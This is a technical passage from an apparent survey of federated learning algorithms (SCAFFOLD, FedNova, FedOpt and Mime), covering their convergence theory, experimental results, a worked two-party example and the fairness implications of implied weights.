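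This rate is not evidence that local steps help. *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning* (2020) compares SCAFFOLD with minibatch SGD, in which each party uses the round's computation to get one accurate gradient at the global model. SCAFFOLD's guarantee is no better than minibatch SGD's with full participation, and with partial participation it is better in some settings and worse in others.

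For quadratic losses with full participation, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that local steps reduce the number of rounds SCAFFOLD needs. With exact gradients and K local steps per round, that number is on the order of (L + δK)/(μK), where δ is the largest difference between a party's curvature and the pooled curvature. More local steps help until K is about L/δ, after which they only waste computation. This holds however far apart the parties' optima are.

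Tovmasvan, Hanzely and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity*, extend the result to other convex losses, using a version of Option I. With exact gradients, the error after R rounds is on the order of (L/K + δ)/R times the squared distance from the starting model to the optimum. They also prove that this version cannot do better in the worst case with a constant step size.

### The original experiments

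Karimireddy and colleagues first tested SCAFFOLD on two artificial quadratic losses. It was twice as fast as gradient descent with two local steps and about five times as fast with ten. Making the parties' gradients up to 100 times more dissimilar slowed FedAvg but not SCAFFOLD.

They then divided EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, among 100 parties. In one version they sorted all the images by label, so that each party saw few characters. In another they assigned 10% of the images at random and sorted the rest. A fifth of the parties took part in each round, and each pass over the data consisted of five local steps. The table gives the number of rounds that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, took to reach 50% test accuracy.

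| Passes per round | SCAFFOLD, sorted | FedAvg, sorted | SCAFFOLD, 10% random | FedAvg, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 258 | 62 | 74 |
| 5 | 152 | 428 | 20 | 34 |
| 10 | 286 | 711 | 16 | 25 |
| 20 | 266 | over 1,000 | 11 | 18 |

Gradient descent with one step per round took 317 rounds on the sorted data and 365 on the other version. FedProx took over 1,000 rounds on the sorted data, but Karimireddy and colleagues set its penalty to 1 without tuning it.

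SCAFFOLD needed the fewest rounds in every row, but each round transfers twice as much data as a FedAvg round, because a control variate is as large as the model. SCAFFOLD still transferred the least data in total on the sorted data. With 10% of the images dealt at random, FedAvg transferred less than SCAFFOLD in every row. With five passes, for example, SCAFFOLD's 20 rounds transferred as much data as 40 rounds of FedAvg, which needed only 34.

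SCAFFOLD and FedAvg also needed fewer rounds when more parties took part in each one. With five passes on the sorted data, SCAFFOLD reached 45% accuracy in 143 rounds with 20 parties per round and in 790 rounds with one. FedAvg took 179 rounds with 20 parties and over 1,000 with one.

The only neural network in these experiments had two layers. After 1,000 rounds, its best accuracy on the sorted data was 80.1% with SCAFFOLD and 78.7% with FedAvg. With 10% random images, the figures were 84.2% and 82.8%. Karimireddy and colleagues called these results preliminary.

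### Traffic, memory and stale control variates

The parties can avoid the extra traffic when all of them join every round. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which each party stores only its correction, c − c_k. The party updates this correction by adding the difference between its final local model and the new global model, divided by Kη. With a server step size of 1, this gives exactly the same corrections as Option II, and the parties exchange only models.

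With partial participation, the server must also send c, because absent parties have not seen the latest models. Each party must store its control variate between rounds. For a model with 100 million 32-bit parameters, this takes 400 megabytes, which is trivial for a hospital but a lot for a phone. Mime, a later method from some of the same researchers, keeps no state on the parties between rounds.

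A party that joins rarely also has an outdated control variate. If it last took part 50 rounds ago, c_k describes its gradient at a much older model, and subtracting it can push the party in the wrong direction. On phones, SCAFFOLD doubles FedAvg's traffic and may bring no benefit. A phone that joins only once has no stored control variate, so its c_k is zero, and c stays small because the server divides the contributions it has received by the whole population. Training is therefore close to FedAvg.

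Tovmasvan and colleagues prove that stale control variates can do harm even when all parties have the same loss. In that case, FedAvg has no drift to correct, and c_k and c should cancel, but they do not if the parties stored their gradients at different times. SCAFFOLD can then lose part of the benefit of local steps.

In *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026), each client joined about every tenth round and trained for many steps. SCAFFOLD collapsed in all five runs on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and in four of five runs on handwritten characters, but it was the most accurate method on the Shakespeare next-character task. It was the only method run without tuning, so a smaller step size might have prevented the collapses.

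In theory, momentum, which mixes the average direction of earlier rounds into each local step, reduces the error that partial participation adds. In SCAFFOLD's guarantee for losses that need not be convex, partial participation multiplies one of the two error terms by (N/S)^(2/3). *Momentum Benefits Non-IID Federated Learning Simply and Provably* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that with momentum the factor is 1 + N^(2/3)/S. For 1,000 parties with ten per round, the factor falls from about 22 to 11, ignoring constants. The paper also proves that FedAvg with momentum converges however much the parties differ, provided all of them take part, so control variates are not the only way to remove drift.

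*Scaffold Extensions for Client Drift Mitigation in Federated Learning* (2026) reviews 33 studies of SCAFFOLD and control variates. The proposed extensions still tend to need extra communication and computation, be sensitive to tuning, and perform worse when heterogeneity is extreme.

### Noisy gradients and deep networks

Mangold and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex losses and small-batch gradients, doubling the number of parties halves the number of gradients each must compute to reach a given accuracy, up to a certain number of parties. The 2020 analysis had obtained a similar speed-up only by combining small local steps with a large server step, which in effect turns SCAFFOLD into minibatch SGD.

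In Mangold and colleagues' simulations, SCAFFOLD's error was below FedAvg's throughout. In logistic regression, its error fell as the number of parties grew to 1,000, but not between 1,000 and 10,000. They also show that SCAFFOLD with a constant step size settles slightly away from the pooled optimum. This small bias comes from gradient noise, not heterogeneity, and part of it does not shrink as more parties join.

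Deep networks pose a larger problem because reducing the step size may not make the control variates more accurate. Their error is proportional to ηKL, where η is the step size, K is the number of local steps and L is a limit on the curvature. The convergence proofs treat L as fixed and choose η to keep the error small. In neural networks, however, the maximum curvature along the training path, called the sharpness, tends to rise until it reaches a level set by the step size. Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization*, found that halving the step size roughly doubled this level, while changing the number of local steps had almost no effect on it. ηL therefore stays roughly constant as η shrinks, and the error grows with K whatever the step size.

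The experiments used small image networks, eight parties and exact gradients. On CIFAR-10, SCAFFOLD's error in estimating the pooled gradient rose and fell with the sharpness, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.81. For FedAvg, the correlations were between −0.16 and 0.16. FedAvg reached a lower training loss than SCAFFOLD in all six CIFAR-10 configurations, for example 0.87 against 0.96. On MNIST digits, where the sharpness stayed low, SCAFFOLD reached the lower loss in all six configurations, for example 0.007 against FedAvg's 0.064. MNIST is easier in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that sharpness is the cause. Depth alone cannot explain the difference, since SCAFFOLD worked well on MNIST with up to seven layers.

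Tovmasvan and colleagues tested a larger network on CIFAR-10 with ten parties that all took part in every round, so rare participation did not affect the results. When the parties had similar data, SCAFFOLD was more accurate than minibatch SGD. When the classes were very unevenly divided, it was less accurate, and the best local step size for 40 local steps fell from 0.2 to 0.00003. SCAFFOLD also did poorly in the 2023 test of gaps by sex and race. Its guarantee of reaching the pooled optimum, which holds for convex losses, is therefore little help in predicting how it will treat groups in a neural network.

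## FedNova (2020): correcting for unequal numbers of local steps

Both parties in the two-party example have so far taken the same number of local steps, but in practice the number varies widely. If every party makes the same number of passes over its data, those with more records take more steps, and if the server closes each round after a fixed time, fast machines take more steps than slow ones. FedProx adds to the variation by accepting updates from parties that haven't finished their local training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* that unequal numbers of local steps cause an error separate from client drift, and proposed FedNova ("federated normalised averaging") to remove it.

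### How unequal work changes the objective

Let p_k = n_k/n be party k's share of the records, K_k its number of local steps, and d_k the average of the gradients it computes during the round. With plain gradient steps, the party's model moves by −ηK_k d_k, so FedAvg changes the global model by

w_{t+1} − w_t = −η Σ_k p_k K_k d_k.

Now write K_eff = Σ_k p_k K_k for the average number of steps, weighted by data. The same update becomes

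w_{t+1} − w_t = −η K_eff Σ_k q_k d_k, where q_k = p_k K_k / K_eff.

The q_k add up to 1 and are the weights that FedAvg implicitly gives the parties. If two parties have the same number of records but one takes ten times as many local steps, that party gets ten times the weight. If the step size is tiny, the local models barely move during a round, and d_k is almost exactly party k's gradient at w_t. FedAvg is then taking gradient steps on Σ_k q_k F_k(w) instead of the pooled loss Σ_k p_k F_k(w) that it should minimise. Wang and colleagues call this mismatch objective inconsistency.

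Objective inconsistency persists as the step size shrinks, while client drift fades. It also arises when all parties have the same curvature, where drift is harmless if they take equal numbers of steps. With equal curvature, as the step size approaches zero, FedAvg converges to the average of the parties' optima weighted by p_k K_k instead of the correct p_k.

Even the standard practice, in which each client makes the same number of passes over its data, has this effect. The number of steps is then proportional to n_k, so the implied weight is proportional to n_k², as Horvath, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedShuffle*. If one hospital has 9,000 records and another has 1,000, they hold 90% and 10% of the data, but their implied weights are 98.8% and 1.2%.

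Wang and colleagues prove that the squared gradient of the pooled loss can stall at a level proportional to χ²κ², however small the step size. Here κ² measures how much the parties' gradients differ, and

χ² = Σ_k (p_k − q_k)² / q_k

measures how far the implied weights are from the data shares. For two parties of equal size that take 2 and 20 steps, χ² is about 2.0. The error disappears if all parties do equal work, which makes χ² zero, or if they all have the same loss, which makes κ² zero.

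### Normalised averaging

FedNova puts the data shares back in place of the implied weights:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η K_eff Σ_k p_k d_k.

Each client trains for as many steps as it can, divides the total change in its model by the number of steps, and sends the server both the result and the step count. The server averages these per-step changes, weighting each by the client's data size, and multiplies the average by K_eff, the effective number of steps.

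If two equally large parties take 2 and 20 steps and change a parameter by −0.2 and +2.0, FedAvg raises the parameter by 0.9. FedNova averages the per-step changes, −0.1 and +0.1, which cancel. The server then multiplies the average by K_eff to keep the effective number of steps per round similar to FedAvg's, though it can choose another multiplier. The parties store nothing between rounds and send only one extra number, so the method suits phones as well as institutions.

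Wang and colleagues prove that FedNova approaches a point where the pooled gradient is zero, even when the loss is not convex and the numbers of steps change from round to round. With m parties, an average of K steps and R rounds, the squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/√(mKR). This guarantee requires a smaller step size for longer training runs. At a fixed step size, client drift leaves a term in the bound proportional to η²κ²K_max(K_max − 1), where K_max is the largest number of steps any party takes, and normalising does not remove this term.

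### Momentum and proximal steps

Dividing by the number of steps is correct only for plain gradient steps. With momentum, each step also repeats part of the previous ones, so early gradients count several times. With FedProx's penalty, each step undoes part of the earlier movement, so early gradients count for less. Wang and colleagues cover these cases by writing the party's total change as

−η Σ_j a_{k,j} g_{k,j},

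where g_{k,j} is the gradient at step j and a_{k,j} is the weight with which it enters the final model. The sum of these weights, A_k, replaces K_k in the formulas for d_k, q_k and K_eff.

| Local method | Weight of gradient j out of K | A for 2 steps | A for 20 steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Momentum, ρ = 0.9 | (1 − ρ^(K−j+1)) / (1 − ρ) | 2.9 | 120.9 | 41.7 |
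| Proximal, ημ = 0.1 | (1 − ημ)^(K−j) | 1.9 | 8.8 | 4.6 |

Here ρ is the share of the previous movement that each step repeats, and the party resets its momentum at the start of every round. Under FedAvg's weighting, momentum roughly quadruples the imbalance between these two parties. The proximal penalty cuts the imbalance by about half but also reduces the effective number of steps per round from 11 to 5.3. If ημ is 1, the imbalance disappears, but each round counts as only one step. FedNova can combine the proximal penalty with correct weights and still multiply by 11, which avoids some of the slowdown.

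The framework does not fit adaptive methods, which adjust each parameter's step size during training. Wang and colleagues left these methods to future work. *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning*, a follow-up with the same first author, showed that adaptive local steps can also cause a lasting error and proposed corrections.

### FedNova in the two-party example

Let Party 1, with curvature 1 and optimum 0, take 2 steps per round, and let Party 2, with curvature 4 and optimum 10, take 20. The implied weights are 1/11 and 10/11. With tiny steps, FedAvg settles where

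1 · 1 · (w − 0) + 10 · 4 · (w − 10) = 0, which gives w = 9.76.

Moving from the pooled optimum of 8 to FedAvg's solution raises Party 1's loss from 32 to 47.6 and lowers Party 2's from 8 to 0.1. If Party 1 had been the faster party, FedAvg would have settled at 2.86. FedNova returns 8 in both cases.

With larger steps, drift comes back:

| Step size | FedAvg, 2 and 20 steps | FedNova, 2 and 20 steps |
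|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 9.76 | 8.00 |
| 0.001 | 9.75 | 7.94 |
| 0.01 | 9.66 | 7.37 |
| 0.1 | 8.40 | 3.45 |

At a step size of 0.1, FedNova ends up much further from 8 than FedAvg. If a round starts at 8, Party 2 reaches its own optimum after a few steps and then barely moves, but FedNova still divides Party 2's movement by 20. Party 2's average gradient is therefore only −1.0, compared with 7.6 for Party 1, and the model falls to 4.37 in one round. In FedAvg the two errors happen to offset each other, because Party 2's extra steps make up for the weight it loses through drift.

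If both parties take ten steps of size 0.1, the implied weights already equal the data shares, so FedNova is the same algorithm as FedAvg and settles at 6.04. FedNova removes only the error caused by unequal numbers of local steps.

Mitra, Jaafar and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning*, prove that for quadratic losses and any fixed step size, FedNova minimises a substitute loss whose minimum generally differs from the pooled optimum. In their simulation of two parties taking 50 and 30 local steps, smaller step sizes brought FedNova closer to the optimum but slowed it down.

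Their own method, FedLin, makes each party's step size inversely proportional to its number of steps. In the example, Party 2 would take its 20 steps with a step size of 0.01, while Party 1 kept 0.1. With that change alone, plain averaging would settle at 7.46. FedLin also applies the same gradient correction as Jiang and colleagues' variant of FedProx, which makes the pooled optimum a fixed point however many steps each party takes.

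### The original experiments and later comparisons

Wang and colleagues first simulated 30 parties with quadratic losses of equal curvature. When every party took 30 steps, FedNova and FedAvg gave the same result. When the parties' step counts ranged from 1 to 96, FedAvg converged to a point away from the optimum, and FedProx got slightly closer but converged more slowly. A method with gradient corrections similar to SCAFFOLD's diverged when the step counts changed randomly each round.

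Wang and colleagues ran their main test on CIFAR-10 images, using an 11-layer network and 16 parties with very different classes and amounts of data. Each party made two passes over its data per round, which took between 16 and 408 local steps. In a second version, each party made a random number of passes between two and five, which took up to 1,020 steps. They tuned the step size for FedAvg and reused it for FedNova, so the tuning did not favour FedNova.

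Flower's *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* later replicated the test with open-source software. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after 100 rounds, averaged over at least three runs.

| Passes | Local steps | FedAvg, original | FedNova, original | FedAvg, replication | FedNova, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plain | 60.7 | 66.3 | 62.4 | 67.0 |
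| 2 | Momentum | 65.3 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| 2 | Proximal | 60.4 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 67.0 |
| 2 to 5 | Plain | 64.2 | 73.2 | 64.3 | 70.5 |
| 2 to 5 | Momentum | 70.4 | 77.1 | 72.8 | 74.3 |
| 2 to 5 | Proximal | 63.7 | 73.4 | 64.5 | 69.3 |

FedNova was ahead in every row, by 5.6 to 9.7 percentage points in the original and by 1.5 to 6.2 in the replication. The rows marked "proximal" under FedAvg are FedProx, which did no better than plain FedAvg in the original.

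Wang and colleagues also ran SCAFFOLD's control variates in the second version. Accuracy was 74.7% with either kind of averaging, which is slightly higher than plain FedNova's but requires twice the communication. The tie makes sense, because accurate control variates keep the model at the pooled optimum regardless of the number of local steps. FedNova with both momentum and control variates reached 79.2%.

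FedNova did less well on other tasks. Horvath and colleagues trained for 1,000 rounds with 16 parties in each. On the Shakespeare next-character task, FedNova reached 43.3% accuracy and FedAvg 48.6%. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset, the two were nearly level at 50.6% and 50.3%. FedShuffle, the method Horvath and colleagues proposed, reached 59.6% on Shakespeare. It divides each party's step size by its number of records, so a party with ten times the data takes ten times as many steps, each a tenth as long. FedNova lets large parties train at full step size and then shrinks their contribution, which wastes some of their progress.

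The server could also give every party the same number of steps, but on Shakespeare this lowered accuracy even further. Accuracy was 35.8% when all parties in a round took as many steps as the smallest party needed for its data, and 37.0% when they took the average number.

Milasheuski, Barbieri and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning Environments*, divided 5,110 patient records among six simulated hospitals to predict strokes. When the hospitals differed only in size, FedNova's accuracy was 75.7% and FedAvg's 75.5% under the most uneven split, and 76.0% and 77.4% under a milder one. These small differences agree with the theory, because hospitals whose patients follow the same distribution have nearly the same loss, so reweighting them changes little. When the hospitals were equally large but had different shares of stroke patients, the two methods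 should have given the same results. Yet their accuracies differed by up to three points after 50 rounds, with FedNova ahead under one split and FedAvg ahead under the other. Differences of that size in this benchmark probably reflect chance or details of the implementation.

### What the implied weights could mean for fairness

Under FedAvg, a party with more data or faster hardware can gain influence that nobody chose to give it. What this does to demographic groups is an inference from the formula, because Wang and colleagues measured only loss and accuracy. Imagine two hospitals with equally many patients. Women make up 70% of the patients at the first, which has old computers and completes 2 steps per round, and 30% at the second, which completes 20. Women are half of all patients, but their share of the objective that FedAvg minimises is only

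(1/11) · 0.7 + (10/11) · 0.3 = 34%.

The same could happen with phones if the owners of cheap models differ from the owners of expensive ones.

A smaller weight does not necessarily widen a fairness gap. The weights hardly matter if one model suits both groups equally well, and if the faster party serves the group with the higher error rate, the extra weight may help that group. FedNova restores weights in proportion to data, so a small group still has a small weight.

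Partial participation can shift the weights in the other direction. FedAvg usually rescales the weights within each round to add up to 1. Horvath and colleagues give an example with three parties that have 1, 2 and 3 records, two of which join each round at random. On average, the smallest party receives 19% of the weight instead of 17%, and the largest 45% instead of 50%. FedNova's published pseudocode rescales the weights the same way.

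Testing whether FedNova narrows gaps between groups would require parties that differ in both group makeup and number of local steps. In the 2023 test of gaps by sex and race, all parties took the same number of steps, so there was nothing for FedNova to correct.

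## FedOpt and Mime (2020): momentum and adaptive steps at the server and on the parties

After each round, a FedAvg server simply replaces the global model with the average of the parties' models. Outside federated learning, engineers usually train neural networks with momentum or adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which give every parameter its own step size. Two methods from 2020 bring these techniques into federated training. FedOpt applies them at the server once per round, and Mime applies them in every local step.

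### The pseudo-gradient

Let Δ_t be the average change in the parties' models during round t, weighted by data size. FedAvg's update is then w_{t+1} = w_t + Δ_t. This is a gradient descent step with step size 1 and −Δ_t in place of the gradient, so *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) calls −Δ_t the pseudo-gradient. It differs from the gradient of the pooled loss because the parties computed all but their first local gradients at points other than w_t. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* traces the idea to earlier work on distributed speech recognition and on meta-learning, which trains models to adapt quickly to new tasks.

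The server can treat −Δ_t as a gradient and pass it to any optimiser. FedOpt is the family of methods in which the parties run one optimiser and the server runs another. FedAvg is the member that uses plain gradient steps at both the parties and the server, with a server step size of 1. FedAvgM adds momentum at the server.

Reddi and colleagues proposed three adaptive members, FedAdagrad, FedAdam and FedYogi. In all three, the parties take plain gradient steps. The server keeps two running records for every parameter, m_t and v_t, and updates the model as follows:

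m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) Δ_t

w_{t+1} = w_t + η_s · m_t / (√v_t + τ)

Here m_t is a fading average of recent changes, which supplies the momentum, and v_t tracks their squared size. The server step size is η_s, and τ is a small constant that stops the division from producing enormous steps. All operations apply to each parameter separately. The methods differ only in how they update v_t:

| Method | v_t |
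|---|---|
| FedAdagrad | v_{t−1} + Δ_t² |
| FedAdam | β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) Δ_t² |
| FedYogi | v_{t−1} − (1 − β₂) Δ_t² · sign(v_{t−1} − Δ_t²) |

FedAdagrad adds up all squared changes since training began, so v_t never falls. FedAdam gradually reduces the weight of old changes, and FedYogi does so more slowly when recent changes are small. Suppose v_t is 1 for some parameter, β₂ is 0.99, and the parameter then doesn't change for 100 rounds. FedAdam's v_t falls to 0.37, so its next step will be about 1.65 times as long as before, while FedYogi's v_t stays at 1. Yogi was designed to avoid cases in which Adam fails to converge. *FedAdaVR* (2026) combines server steps of this type with variance reduction for rounds in which few parties take part.

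FedOpt takes its adaptive steps at the server, so the parties send what they would send under FedAvg and store nothing between rounds. Running an adaptive optimiser on each party and averaging the parties' records of squared changes at the server, as the earlier method AdaAlter did, would double traffic in both directions and require more memory on the parties.

### Why rare features benefit

In text, a few words are very common and most are rare. If a party's data do not contain a rare word, local training barely changes that word's parameters, and averaging dilutes the changes from the few parties that have it.

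Suppose 50 parties train in each round, and each party that has a given word moves that word's parameter by 0.01, always in the same direction. A common word occurs at all 50 parties, so its parameter changes by an average of 0.01 in every round. A rare word occurs at one party in every tenth round, so its average change is 0.0002 in those rounds and zero in the rest. After 100 rounds, FedAvg has moved the common word's parameter by 1 and the rare word's by 0.002, so the common word's has moved 500 times as far.

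FedAdagrad divides each change by the square root of the parameter's accumulated squared changes. If τ is negligible, the common parameter moves by 18.6 times the server step size and the rare one by 5.0 times, so the ratio between them shrinks to less than 4. With τ = 0.001, which is larger than the rare parameter's average change, the ratio is about 19. A smaller τ therefore makes the method more adaptive. It also amplifies noise, because each change to the rare parameter comes from a single party and reflects the peculiarities of that party's data.

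### The 2020 experiments

Reddi and colleagues compared the methods on seven tasks. Three of their five datasets came divided among natural parties: writers of handwritten characters (EMNIST), speaking roles in Shakespeare, and 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow. They split the other two, the CIFAR image sets, artificially among 500 parties with 100 images each. Each round involved 50 parties for predicting the next word on Stack Overflow and ten for the other tasks, and each of these parties made one pass over its data. Training lasted 1,500 to 4,000 rounds.

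The models were small even for 2020. The next-word prediction model had about four million parameters. The table gives the validation results from *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, averaged over the last 100 rounds.

| Task | FedAdagrad | FedAdam | FedYogi | FedAvgM | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, accuracy (%) | 72.1 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 77.4 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-100 images, accuracy (%) | 47.9 | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 44.7 |
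| EMNIST characters, accuracy (%) | 85.1 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Shakespeare, next character, accuracy (%) | 57.5 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| Stack Overflow, next word, accuracy (%) | 23.8 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 23.8 | 19.5 |
| Stack Overflow, tags found in top five guesses (%) | 67.1 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 36.9 | 30.0 |
| EMNIST image compression, error × 1,000 | 4.20 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.65 | 6.47 |

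The largest gain was in predicting tags for forum posts, where FedAdagrad found more than twice as many correct tags as FedAvg. Momentum alone helped little there, which fits the explanation about rare words. On the CIFAR images, momentum accounted for nearly all of the improvement. FedAvgM matched FedAdam, while FedAdagrad, which ran without momentum, did worse than FedAvg on CIFAR-10. For next-word prediction, momentum or adaptive steps alone added 4.3 percentage points, and the two together added 5.7. On handwritten characters and Shakespeare, all five methods were within 0.7 points of each other.

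FedAvg was a stronger baseline here than in most comparisons, because Reddi and colleagues tuned its server step size as well as its local one. They found FedAdam and FedYogi easier to tune than FedAvgM. For next-word prediction, the adaptive methods worked well with many combinations of server and local step sizes, whereas FedAvgM worked well with only a few local step sizes for each server step size. Setting τ to 0.001 worked nearly as well as the best value on almost every task.

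Reddi and colleagues concluded that adaptive server steps work well under moderate, naturally occurring heterogeneity. They thought more extreme heterogeneity might also require control variates, which FedOpt can accommodate. They did not measure outcomes for groups, and listed the effect of adaptive methods on fairness as a question for future research.

### A faster route to the same fixed point

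None of these server optimisers corrects client drift. Once the global model has stopped changing, m_t must be zero, because the divisor √v_t + τ is always positive. Since m_t is a fading average of the parties' changes, Δ_t must be zero as well. These optimisers therefore have the same resting points as FedAvg, namely the models at which the parties' changes cancel.

In the two-party example, with ten local steps of size 0.1, the average change is

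Δ(w) = 4.97 − 0.823w.

This is zero at w = 6.04, regardless of how the server uses it. The table shows the model after selected rounds, starting from 0. FedAdam uses a server step size of 1, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.99 and τ = 0.001.

| Round | FedAvg | Server step 1.2 | FedAdam | Local step 0.01, server step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.97 | 5.96 | 1.00 | 6.70 |
| 2 | 5.85 | 6.04 | 2.33 | 7.63 |
| 3 | 6.01 | 6.04 | 3.85 | 7.76 |
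| 5 | 6.04 | 6.04 | 6.92 | 7.78 |
| 9 | 6.04 | 6.04 | 9.47 | 7.78 |
| Fixed point | 6.04 | 6.04 | 6.04 | 7.78 |

A slightly larger server step reaches 6.04 in two rounds instead of four. FedAdam's momentum carries the model past 6.04, and past the pooled optimum of 8, before it turns back in the tenth round. With a constant server step size, the model may keep oscillating slightly around 6.04, the only point where it can settle. Stopping training early can therefore change the result. After six rounds, FedAdam happens to be at 8.16, much closer to the pooled optimum than FedAvg ever gets.

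The last column ends closer to 8 because the local steps are ten times shorter, and a larger server step makes up for the lost speed. FedOpt can reduce drift indirectly through this combination, and the guarantee that Reddi and colleagues prove for FedAdagrad and FedAdam depends on it. With full participation, bounded gradients and a local step size that shrinks as 1/√R, the squared gradient of the pooled loss falls in proportion to 1/√(NKR), where N is the number of parties, K the number of local steps and R the number of rounds. Shrinking only the server step size would leave the drift from local training in place.

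Charles and Konečný prove that, with several local steps, only a local step size of zero guarantees that the substitute loss has the same stationary points as the true one. The remedy is harder to apply in a real network than in the one-parameter example, because the directions of sharpest curvature in the loss limit the server step size.

*Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026), an analysis of models for long sequences, notes that FedAdam does not directly reduce drift because it leaves local training unchanged. Even without removing drift, FedOpt could change a deep network's errors, including how those errors are distributed across groups. This is because the parties' updates may cancel out at many different models, and two server optimisers can settle at different ones.

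Researchers also use the pseudo-gradient to train language models, where drift between parties may not arise. DiLoCo (2023) lets separate groups of processors train for many steps, then applies Nesterov momentum, which looks ahead along the current direction, to the average change. The pseudo-code in *SNOO* (2025) shows that all the workers draw their batches from the same distribution, so their data do not pull them towards different optima. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025) proves that Nesterov momentum at the server makes the drift terms in the error bound shrink faster with the number of rounds than in FedAvg.

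### Mime: a correction that needs no memory

SCAFFOLD's control variates correct the direction of local steps, but they need parties that return often. *Mime* (Karimireddy, Jaggi and colleagues, 2020) calculates how often parties return in realistic simulations. With 20 of 3,400 EMNIST writers per round, each writer takes part about six times in 1,000 rounds, so a stored control variate is typically almost 200 rounds old. With 50 Stack Overflow users per round, the average user takes part 0.15 times, which means most users never join.

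Reddi and colleagues had seen the consequences in their tests, where SCAFFOLD performed almost the same as FedAvg on Stack Overflow and worse than the other methods on the other datasets.

Mime replaces the stored gradients with fresh ones. It can imitate any standard optimiser that has a rule U for moving the parameters and a rule V for updating its own statistics, such as momentum or Adam's squared gradients. Call these statistics s. A round then runs as follows:

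1. The server picks the round's parties and sends them the global model w and the statistics s.
2. Each party computes the gradient at w on all its data. The server averages these gradients and sends the average, c, back to the parties.
3. Each party copies w into a local model y and takes K local steps. In each, it draws a small batch, computes g = ∇F_k(y) − ∇F_k(w) + c with both gradients on that batch, and moves y ← y − η · U(g, s).
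4. The server averages the local models to get the new global model, and uses V to update s with c.

For momentum, U(g, s) is (1 − β)g + βs, where s is an exponential moving average of past gradients. Mime keeps s fixed during the local steps, so one party's unusual data cannot distort it partway through a round. It also computes s only from gradients at the global model, whereas momentum in FedAvgM accumulates pseudo-gradients that already include drift. Karimireddy and colleagues say that FedAvgM's momentum therefore only speeds up convergence to the wrong point.

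The formula for g resembles SCAFFOLD's corrected gradient, but both parts of the correction come from the current round, and c covers only that round's participants. At the first local step, y equals w, so every party moves in the same direction. After that, the parties' steps differ only to the extent that each party's gradient changes along its own path. Using the same batch for both gradients also cancels much of the noise from batch sampling.

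MimeLite leaves out the correction, so a party uses its ordinary gradient, g = ∇F_k(y), but still applies the server's fixed statistics in every local step. The server and parties no longer need to exchange c before local training, but the parties must still send their gradients at w so that the server can update s. With plain gradient steps there are no statistics to apply, and MimeLite is the same as FedAvg.

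### Mime in the two-party example

With plain gradient steps, ten local steps of size 0.1 and both parties in every round, Mime moves w from 0 to 9.00, 7.88, 8.02 and 8.00 over four rounds. At w = 8, c is zero and neither party's local steps change w. Mime therefore has the same fixed point as SCAFFOLD, the pooled optimum, but doesn't store anything at the parties.

MimeLite stays at 6.04 with plain steps but settles at 7.98 with a momentum weight β of 0.9. Most of this improvement comes from the smaller weight on each party's own gradient, which makes a local step of 0.1 equivalent to one of 0.01. FedAvg with steps of 0.01 already settles at 7.78. The fixed momentum then removes about nine tenths of the remaining error, because it pushes both parties back towards 8 whenever the global model is away from that value.

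Mime needs several parties in the same round. If only one takes part, c is that party's own gradient, the correction cancels out, and Mime with plain steps is the same as FedAvg. Mime therefore removes the drift that local steps cause, but it does not remove the noise from choosing parties, as SCAFFOLD can.

### What the theorems assume

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a round of Mime is equivalent to one step of the imitated optimiser on a central computer, with step size Kη and a small error in the gradient. For smooth losses and small enough steps, the squared error is at most proportional to (Kη)² times the average squared size of the participants' mean gradient. With full participation, the error disappears as the model approaches a point where the pooled gradient is zero. MimeLite's bound has two extra terms that remain there: G², which limits how much gradients differ between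 parties, and the small-batch noise divided by K.

This result shows that Mime is about as good as central training that takes no local steps. A further theorem shows when local steps help. Like SCAFFOLD's result for quadratic losses, it assumes that each party's curvature is close to the pooled curvature:

‖∇²F_k(w) − ∇²f(w)‖ ≤ δ for every party and every model w.

Here ∇² is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature in every direction. The condition must hold even for the loss on a single batch. In the two-party example, δ is 1.5.

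Let L limit the curvature of the pooled loss, let S be the number of parties per round, and let F be the amount by which the starting loss exceeds the minimum. With at least L/δ local steps, one version of Mime brings the squared gradient down to ε in a number of rounds of the order of

δGF/(√S · ε^{3/2}) + G²/(Sε) + δF/ε.

No algorithm without local steps can do better than a similar expression with L in place of δ. If δ is a hundredth of L, Mime needs at least 100 local steps per round, and the first and last terms shrink a hundredfold. If δ is close to L, local steps bring no advantage. The proof does not require the losses to be quadratic, or even convex. Karimireddy and colleagues made this result central when they published the work in 2021 under a new title, *Breaking the centralized barrier for cross-device federated learning*.

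The theorem covers momentum-based variance reduction, a modified form of momentum, but not the ordinary momentum, Adam and Adagrad used in the experiments. In the version for MimeLite, the guarantee does not improve with more parties per round. Both versions assume a fixed limit on curvature, although Khandelwal and colleagues found that the maximum curvature in neural networks rises as the step size falls.

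### Mime's original experiments

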